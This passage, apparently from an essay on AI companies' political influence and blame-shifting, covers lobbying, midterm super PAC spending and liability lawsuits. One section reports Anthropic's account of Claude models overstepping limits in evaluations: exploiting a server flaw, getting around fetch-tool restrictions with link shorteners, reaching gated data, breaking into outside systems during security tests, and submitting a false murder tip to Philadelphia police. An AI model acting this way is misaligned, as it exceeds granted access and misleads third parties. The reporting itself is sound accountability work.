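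Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation publicly are much less supportive in private. OpenAI is a documented case. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to regulate powerful AI models. The following month *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act. In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, and asked for a narrow reading of the rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites the paper as an example of regulatory capture. OpenAI told *Time* that EU policymakers had asked for the paper, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

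This answer is partly convincing, because eight months separate the two statements and a company can consistently want regulation in general while objecting to one definition in one bill. But Europeans who heard Altman call for rules in 2023 could not have known which rules OpenAI had argued against. They learned this through a reporter's freedom of information request, after the company had already made its case.

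Written comments on proposed US regulations are much easier to find. Federal agencies post most of them on a public website, regulations.gov, and must consider them before issuing a final rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little sign that companies use their technical knowledge to overwhelm regulators, as the theory of "information capture" predicts. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

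The result covers only what commenters cite, and regulators may still give a company's comment more weight. Earlier research on other subjects found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, while ordinary citizens have less. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments as too short to contain much substance, four-fifths of them written by individuals. They also excluded mass-produced comments, which have little measurable effect on final rules. A citizen who wants a regulator to listen needs either to know enough to write something specific or to support an organisation that does.

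### Registered lobbying and its totals

Companies that lobby the US federal government must file quarterly reports, which the Senate publishes online. Each report lists the total spent, the topics, and the chambers or agencies that the lobbyists contacted. It does not have to include the company's position on a bill, what its lobbyists said or which legislator they met. Advocacy of this kind came up in 13 of the 17 interviews.

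Meta's lobbying reports, for example, list bills on children's online safety among their topics. One of these is the Kids Online Safety Act. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) alleges that Meta worked behind the scenes to insert a clause that would have given the industry immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. Issue One, a nonprofit that wants less money in politics, includes no reply from Meta. Readers can't confirm or refute the allegation from Meta's filings, because a company lists the same topic whether it supports or opposes a bill.

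The totals are easier to check. The table gives Issue One's figures for the first half of 2026, in millions of dollars. The January to March figures appear in a newsletter by the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | almost 6.0 | about 13 |
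| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | about 3.0 | about 5.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | about 3.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | about 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the newer companies. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Between July and September 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same months, 23% more than in the previous quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

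The published totals do not always agree. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million between April and June, but Issue One's figures for them add up to $4.4 million. Double counting may explain the gap, because a company's own report already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and adding those firms' reports counts that money again. Axios gives $2.9 million for Google in the first quarter, while Issue One gives $4.1 million for Alphabet. Google files through more than one company, so a total that leaves one out is too low.

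None of these figures shows spending on AI policy alone, because companies need not split their lobbying spending by topic. Meta, for example, also lobbies on privacy, encryption and children's safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts the fees that outside firms earned from AI lobbying in 2025 at almost $130 million, but this counts the whole fee even when AI was one of several topics. The lobbying register also omits some spending. Forbes Tate, one of the top 20 firms by AI revenue, advises the defence company TurbineOne on its messaging but is not registered to lobby for it, so nobody has to disclose those fees.

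The number of lobbyists gives a rough idea of whom legislators hear from. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that corporations and their trade groups made up 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, had the most with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

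A trade group such as the Chamber files lobbying reports like any company, so citizens can see what it spends but not which members pushed for its position. A company can therefore praise regulation under its own name while its trade group fights the bill. Wei and colleagues heard that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, that the largest members may have the most control, and that governments tend to defer to what looks like an industry consensus. The reporter who asks the maker of the hiring software about its fairness principles could also ask which trade groups it belongs to and whether it agrees with them about the audit bill.

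### Funded research and the news

Lobbying reports do not list grants to universities, so readers have to look for a funding statement in each paper, and a statement about one project may leave out a lab's other sponsors. Industry influence over academia came up in ten of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted. Companies pay for labs and conferences, and academics who want to study large models often need the companies' computers. Birhane and colleagues describe scholars who draw a salary from a technology company while publishing under their university's name.

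A company can gain this influence by finding academics who already agree with it and offering them a professorship or a seat on an advisory board. The researchers stay honest and don't change their minds for money, but legislators hear from more people on the company's side. Checking a single paper for bias would not reveal this imbalance, because it comes from whose work gets funded.

News coverage can have a similar imbalance. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which journalists quoted corporate sources far more than any others, and none of the 25 people or organisations they quoted most often came from civil society. Most people learn about AI from the news, so the public understanding that is supposed to check AI companies comes partly from those companies.

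### Super PACs and nonprofits

Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel in early 2024, but that has since changed. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes the reports. But people need to know which committees to look for, because names such as American Mission or Jobs and Democracy PAC don't suggest a connection with AI.

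The reports can also conceal where the money goes. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on election money, filed a complaint in May 2026 against American Mission and another super PAC, Think Big. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending to two corporations in Delaware that were formed on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If so, voters could see that the committees had spent over $10 million but not who had made the advertisements.

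Nonprofits that campaign on political issues reveal the least, because they don't have to name their donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes one such group, Build American AI, which runs advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. According to the Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), *WIRED* reported in May 2026 that Build American AI had paid TikTok and Instagram influencers for promotional posts, and that the influencers did not disclose the payment. Without that disclosure, viewers may take the posts for personal opinions and have no reason to ask who paid for them.

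Donors can also fund a super PAC through a nonprofit. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. Between April and June, Public First Action gave almost $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic has stipulated that its money must not go towards elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The public cannot check this, because the super PAC's report names the nonprofit but not its donors. Even if the $10 million came entirely from other donors, a gift that covers the nonprofit's other work leaves more of those donors' money free for elections. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing its gift when it could have kept quiet.

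Congress could close much of the disclosure gap by passing two bills, the DISCLOSE Act and the Honest Ads Act. They would require every group that spends on federal campaigns to name its major donors, and would extend the rules to online advertisements. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in 2010 that the government may require political spenders to disclose their donors.

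### Two networks in the 2026 midterms

Two networks spent most of the AI money in the congressional elections of November 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. The network supports Republican candidates through American Mission and Democratic candidates through Think Big.

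Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws unless adequate federal laws replace them. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans through Defending Our Values PAC. Its funding contradicts an advocate of regulation who told POGO that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

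Most of this spending is not ethics lobbying in Floridi's sense. An advertisement that attacks a candidate does not appeal to ethics or self-regulation, even if its sponsors hope to avoid a law. Public First appeals to safety, but in favour of legislation. It would come closer to ethics lobbying if it promoted weak rules to prevent better ones. Commercial rivalry is also a factor. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that the fight mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

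Voters could easily have missed that the campaigns were about AI. Moore reports that, as of February 2026, Leading the Future's advertisements mostly did not mention it, and compares them with the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign. News Times (2026) describes both networks' advertisements as generic and their sponsors' names as uninformative. A network that expects its cause to be unpopular has good reason to talk about something else. Public understanding of AI is less help against such advertisements than against misleading claims about AI, because they contain no claim about AI for voters to recognise as misleading.

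The biggest contest was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state legislator, ran in the June Democratic primary. He had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. At least one advertisement in this race did mention AI law, warning that acts like his would create a chaotic patchwork of state rules. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

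After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. Campaign finance observers told him that the networks had noticed how unpopular the industry had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

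Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why the totals differ

Reported totals for AI money in the midterms range from $37 million to $250 million, mostly because the figures measure different things. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) gives the figure for Leading the Future's fundraising, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the $250 million figure.

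| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| over $140 million | money that Leading the Future and affiliated groups said they had raised by April | Axios |
| over $180 million | gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits in both camps, as of September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $43.3 million | spending by AI super PACs on congressional races by mid-June | Michigan Public |
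| $50.7 million | spending by the two networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle | Stan |
| $250 million | spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |

White's total includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, which leaves about $80 million for AI, consistent with the other estimate of $79 million. The $79 million is the best figure for spending on Congress, but it excludes the super PACs that Meta funds to influence AI policy in Texas and California. The sums raised are much larger, partly because Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, and partly because money also went to state races and to nonprofits, whose spending is harder to trace.

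The figures for the Bores race differ less. Stan's add up to about $23 million, while Sledge gives $21.3 million for the two networks. The gap may come from crypto investor Chris Larsen's separate super PAC, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores.

Success rates can be even more misleading than totals. Fairshake, the main crypto network, advertised that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC that puts small sums into safe seats can claim a success rate above 90% without changing any result. Leading the Future also favoured safe seats, so its victories are also weaker evidence of influence than they appear.

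### Did informed voters beat the lobby?

Several explanations fit the midterm results, and some fit better than the hopeful one, which is that voters recognized the industry's attempt to buy a friendly Congress and rejected it. If that explanation is right, the midterms are an example of public understanding checking the power of AI companies.

One network wanted lighter rules for AI and the other wanted stricter ones, so voters who could tell them apart would have treated them differently. But Republicans lost whichever network had supported them. A national swing towards the Democrats, who won Senate races in Ohio and South Carolina, would produce this pattern even if no voter had heard of either network. The Bores race cannot show whether voters told the networks apart, because both leading candidates favoured AI safety.

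Candidate quality also matters. When crypto super PACs lost several primaries earlier in the year, White could not tell whether voters resented the money or the industry had opposed strong candidates. She thinks the general election suggests a backlash, but her evidence is mostly about crypto, and the swing could explain much of it.

Dislike of data centers is the explanation with the most direct support, since people voted on the data centers themselves. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Meta had run a multimillion-dollar campaign presenting data centers as a boon to farming towns. The votes suggest that such publicity has limited effect on people who can see for themselves what a project would do to their town. Few people have comparable experience of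 a safety test or of a clause that overrides state law. Someone can vote against a data center because of the noise without knowing who is lobbying Congress. Fear of losing a job to AI, which Sledge gives as another source of the backlash, doesn't require that knowledge either.

The networks' retreat from close races is better evidence that the public had some influence. If the observers are right, the industry's unpopularity deterred it from those races before anyone voted. But the networks then spent the money on safe seats, where it can still earn a future legislator's goodwill. This fits the theory that business does best when few people are watching. White expected the winning network to use its victories as a threat to other candidates. Leading the Future now has fewer impressive victories to use this way, which may make it easier for a legislator to support strict rules.

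The polls that Campaign Legal Center and Moore cite do not show whether voters recognised the lobbying, because the pollsters did not ask who voters thought had paid for the advertisements. In one of the polls, also by Gallup, 97% of Americans favoured regulating AI, so support for regulation can hardly distinguish voters who recognised the lobbying from those who did not. A better test would show people one of the generic advertisements, ask them who was behind it, and then tell a random half of them the answer. If learning the sponsor's identity made people less willing to vote for its candidate, disclosure could change votes. If it did not, naming the donors would do little to weaken the lobby's influence on elections, though the names might still be useful to reporters and rival candidates.

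## Responsibility shirking: how blame for harm moves away from developers

A developer that fails to stop a law can still escape its obligations under that law if someone else takes the blame for harm its product causes. Its lawyers sometimes argue in court that someone else is responsible, and a judge can test that argument. A press statement or the wording of a report can also shift blame, and then readers have to notice it for themselves.

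### Why AI makes blame easy to move

Four words from Floridi's account of shirking fit the hiring software: "distant", "diminished", "delegated" and "distributed". The developer is distant from the applicants because it never meets them. Its part looks diminished because the software only ranks people, and an employer could always ignore the ranking. The employer has delegated reading applications to a machine, so no manager remembers turning anyone down. Responsibility is distributed among the people who collected the data, trained the model, sold it and chose the settings, so each of them can truthfully say that they did not reject any applicant. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands.

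Blame is harder to assign for modern AI than for most older software, because no engineer writes the sentences a chatbot produces. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), who work for an AI company, explain in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a language model estimates the probability of each next word or piece of a word from patterns in its training data. In practice, nobody can say precisely why it produced one continuation rather than another. They conclude that people who ask a chatbot for advice feel they are talking to a counsellor, although no single person is responsible for what it tells them.

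However, their own description of the technology includes several decisions that people made. They note that design decisions, training data and safety training all shape a model's behaviour, and that a chatbot seems to remember its users only because of how the company built the product around the model.

When developers escape blame for harm, it often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator who had only limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. She argues, for example, that public accounts of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447 focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had left them confused.

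In a later case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. The Board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers as a contributing factor. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

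Vasquez was partly to blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that seldom needed her to intervene, and people are known to do this badly. Blaming her alone lets people overlook the responsibility of whoever designed the job.

### Blaming the user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, including design defect and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. The difference matters for shirking because strict liability can hold a company responsible for harm caused by a product defect without the proof of carelessness that negligence requires.

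OpenAI answered in November 2025 with two arguments. The first disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Any defendant may argue this, and a jury may find some of it persuasive. The second argument places the responsibility on Adam. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) quotes the company as attributing the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

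"Unforeseeable" is the hardest word in that list to defend. A month before the filing, OpenAI had estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to about 1.2 million people. The company may not have had this figure while Adam was alive, but it knew that very large numbers of people, including teenagers, confided in its product. His parents also allege that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. The 100 referrals to help show that a safeguard was working, but also that the product repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

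The courts have not yet decided who is right. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI as of 1 December 2026, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* describes families still finding out whether the law can hold a developer responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on 14 October.

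Some early rulings have gone against developers, but none decides who was responsible. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that a judge allowed most of a family's claims against the companion chatbot maker Character.AI to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case.

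Another suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he had "substantial doubt" that a parallel state court case would resolve every issue. His ruling decides only that the federal case may continue.

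### Blaming the machine or another firm

Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot for giving a customer wrong advice. Jake Moffatt used the airline's website in November 2022 to book a flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel, and it pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

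Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote in 2024 that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is Rivers' reading of the argument, though many retellings attribute it to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to know which parts were accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

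The decision is often cited, but it doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a deployer. At the tribunal, Moffatt brought no claim against whoever built the chatbot, and Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked.

Everyday language can shift blame onto the AI, as Air Canada tried to do in court with an argument few companies would now repeat. *Ethical AI*, an essay on a Springer Nature site for researchers, objects to the phrase in its title because it directs judgment at the tool instead of the people who chose the data and approved the release. It argues that buyers then ask a vendor whether its AI is ethical, when they should ask who audited the training data and who is liable for a discriminatory result. The essay has no evidence that the phrase changes what buyers do, but its advice is sound because the specific questions require a vendor to provide names and documents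 instead of just saying yes.

Developers can also argue that the company using their software is responsible for any harm, as in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected each time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but she let Mobley argue that it had acted as the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated.

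Lin's reasoning is useful well beyond this case. Delegation normally makes it less clear who is responsible, but she treated it as a possible reason to hold the developer to the employer's duties. Her reasoning does not excuse the employer, since one company's liability does not cancel another's.

### Disclaimers and terms of service

A company can also ask users to accept the blame before anything goes wrong. Lawler reports that in the Raine case, OpenAI cited terms of use that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards or use it for self-harm. OpenAI also relied on a clause limiting its liability, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). NBC News reported that under this clause, use of the product is "at your sole risk".

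A ban on using a chatbot for self-harm is hardest to follow for the people it is meant to protect, such as a teenager in crisis. A ban on unsupervised minors protects nobody unless the company checks ages. These terms may still matter legally, but they are poor evidence that the company did its part to prevent harm.

A disclaimer moves responsibility fairly when the person who receives it has both a reason to check and the means to do so. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, relying partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong. The court also found no proof of negligence or of damage to the host. The journalist could check the claim against the real court document, soon established that it was false and never published it. Moffatt, by contrast,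 was reading the airline's own website and had no particular reason to doubt it.

A disclaimer cannot bind someone who never accepted it. Soelberg's family has brought two suits, and the one in state court is on behalf of his mother's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. She was not a party to whatever her son agreed to when he opened an account. The rejected applicants are in the same position, because the contract is between the developer and the employer.

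### Experiments on who gets the blame

Unlike judges, members of the public do not have to give reasons for placing responsibility on one party or another, and psychologists have found that they react differently when an algorithm is involved.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies with more than 3,900 participants in the United States, Canada and Norway. Participants read about hiring that discriminated against women, where either a person or an algorithm had made the selection. They were less outraged when it was an algorithm, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers attributed the difference to participants' belief that an algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm reduced inequality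 than when employees did.

It is a mistake to excuse the company, even though it is reasonable to think that the software bears women no ill will. The company chose the software and could have tested it, and the women lost the same jobs with or without ill will.

Knowing about AI did not correct this mistake. In a study of more than 150 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination than those who said they knew less. This correlation relies on people's own estimates of their knowledge, so it does not show that a course on AI would have the same effect, but it is evidence against the idea that technical understanding makes people hold companies to account. In another of the studies, participants were more outraged when they learned that male programmers had created the algorithm at a company known for sexist practices.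 This supports Floridi's view that education against ethics washing should consist of facts about companies.

It is less clear whether a humanlike AI draws blame away from its company. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies of moral wrongs involving AI, in which people blamed an AI more when they saw it as having a humanlike mind. The company received less blame when participants had to divide the blame among those involved, but not when they rated each party separately. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports experiments on brands with results closer to the opposite. Consumers generally forgave a brand more readily for an algorithm's error than for a person's, but this advantage shrank when the algorithm had human features.

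The two results may be compatible. People can see a humanlike AI as a culprit in its own right or as an employee, and they usually expect a company to answer for its employees. Joo's contrast between dividing blame and rating it is also a warning for reporters, because asking "was it the company or the machine?" encourages readers to divide responsibility as if there were a fixed amount of it.

Experimental evidence also supports the moral crumple zone. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave participants descriptions of fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. The Tempe crash was roughly this second kind of case, and the researchers feared that juries would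 underreact to faults in automated cars.

All these studies asked people to judge short stories about strangers, and most took place before chatbots became common. None tested whether teaching people about AI changes whom they blame. Simply reminding people that they are dealing with a machine may not be enough. Bertina and Shakeri cite research showing that people readily attribute a mind to anything that converses responsively, even when they know it is artificial.

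### What Anthropic reported about its own models

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four categories of actions that its Claude models took on real websites without the company intending them: running commands on a server through a flaw in its software, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages.

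The case that drew the most attention happened in Philadelphia. The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street in question. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached homicide investigators.

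102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story, reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nine days may be a reasonable time to find out what happened, but the 72 days are harder to defend, because Anthropic was running the model itself and nobody else was in a position to notice.

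Claude is the actor in each of the report's four categories, while Anthropic appears as "we" when it observes, notifies and briefs. In its account of the Philadelphia case, quoted by 102.5 The Bone, the company lists several things Claude was instructed not to do, such as logging in or buying anything, and adds that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". That sentence does not identify who wrote the instructions. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", which it defines, as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), as working around a restriction instead of stopping. This describes a tendency of the model, and it does not seem to explain the Philadelphia case, where by the company's own account no instruction prohibited submitting the form.

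It would be unfair to equate this with Air Canada's defence. Nobody had sued Anthropic when it told the police and published the case. It admitted the gap in its instructions, said it was changing its training, and never suggested that Claude should be held responsible for the tip instead. A report on how models behave will also have the model as the subject of many sentences. The wording still matters, because Anthropic was developer, deployer and user at once, so Floridi's four words give it little excuse. It should have been easy to write that a team at the company sent a model onto live websites without deciding whether it could submit forms.

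*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean-language summary on a programmers' forum, adds that Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring. Anthropic also thinks that clearer test instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but accepts that it cannot rely on clear instructions alone because real users set ambiguous tasks every day. This concession is valuable because a developer that expects ambiguous requests will find it hard to blame a customer for making one.

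Disclosure let the police search their own records and confirm that they had received the tip and what had happened to it. Outsiders cannot check most of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic itself judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia the impact was small because the tip went to spam, and officials did not explain why. No one has described any role that Anthropic's safeguards played in limiting the impact there.

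An earlier disclosure shows what outside scrutiny can add. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of other organisations during security tests. All four tests came from the same outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but "due to a misconfiguration" they did. The phrase leaves open who made the mistake. Anthropic had good reason to check the connection itself, because it was running its models without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, but a reader could easily conclude that the partner alone was at fault.

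Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents because it overlooked some of the transcripts. Anthropic came across the ones that led to the fourth only while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### When a gap in responsibility is real

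A developer could object that all this assumes someone is to blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the classic case that there may be no such person. We hold people responsible for what they can control and foresee. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so neither had the required control. Blaming them would be unjust and blaming the machine makes no sense, so nobody is to blame for the harm.

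Matthias is right about particular outputs, since nobody at OpenAI could have predicted a given sentence in a given conversation. But companies make decisions about whole products, and they can foresee much more about a product than about a single output. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in ten million conversations and has a billion conversations a day. Its developer cannot say which conversations will go wrong, but it can expect about 100 of them every day. It also decides whether to release the product in that state, how closely to monitor it and how to respond once the danger is apparent.

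A company can also be responsible in one sense but not in another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culpability, the duty to explain oneself to those affected, accountability to the public, and the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. Even if nobody is culpable for an unforeseen failure, the company can still owe an explanation, compensation and a repair. Strict product liability already works roughly this way. A company shirks responsibility when it uses a lack of culpability to excuse itself from its other duties.

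Users and deployers carry part of the responsibility, and sometimes most of it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Checking citations is part of a lawyer's job, and the two lawyers stood by the decisions even after the other side could not find them. An employer that sets its screening software to reject anyone with a career gap has made that choice itself. If developers had to answer for everything, deployers would have little reason to test what they buy.

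A developer can therefore be justified in pointing to somebody else. The sign of shirking is that it describes the other party's fault instead of accounting for its own conduct. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine broke its rules may be accurate, but it does not address whether the product should have kept talking to him.

### Questions that locate responsibility

Outsiders can make more progress by asking about specific decisions than by asking who is to blame. *Ethical AI* recommends questions that lead to a person "with a name, a title, and an institutional address". Four such questions work for most of the cases above.

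Someone at Uber chose to switch off the emergency braking, and someone at Anthropic chose to run a model on random web pages. For the hiring software, the developer chose the training data and the employer chose the cut-off score. A company that is asked who made such a choice and blames "the system" or "the instructions" has not answered the question.

Who could have prevented a harm depends on what each party knew and controlled at the time. Moffatt could in theory have followed the link and read the policy, but Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot for every customer at once. Vasquez could have braked, and Uber could have made the car brake by designing its software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

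**Who profited?** Profit shows who had a reason to accept the risk and who can afford to pay for the harm, though it does not prove fault. The developer earns money from each employer that uses the software, the employer saves the wages of the people who used to read applications, and the applicants gain nothing.

The employer can try to repair the harm by reconsidering the people it turned down, although it may not know which of them the software treated unfairly. Only the developer can change the model for all its customers, and often only the developer has the records needed to tell how many other applicants lost a job in the same way.

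## Can people be taught to recognise misleading corporate claims?

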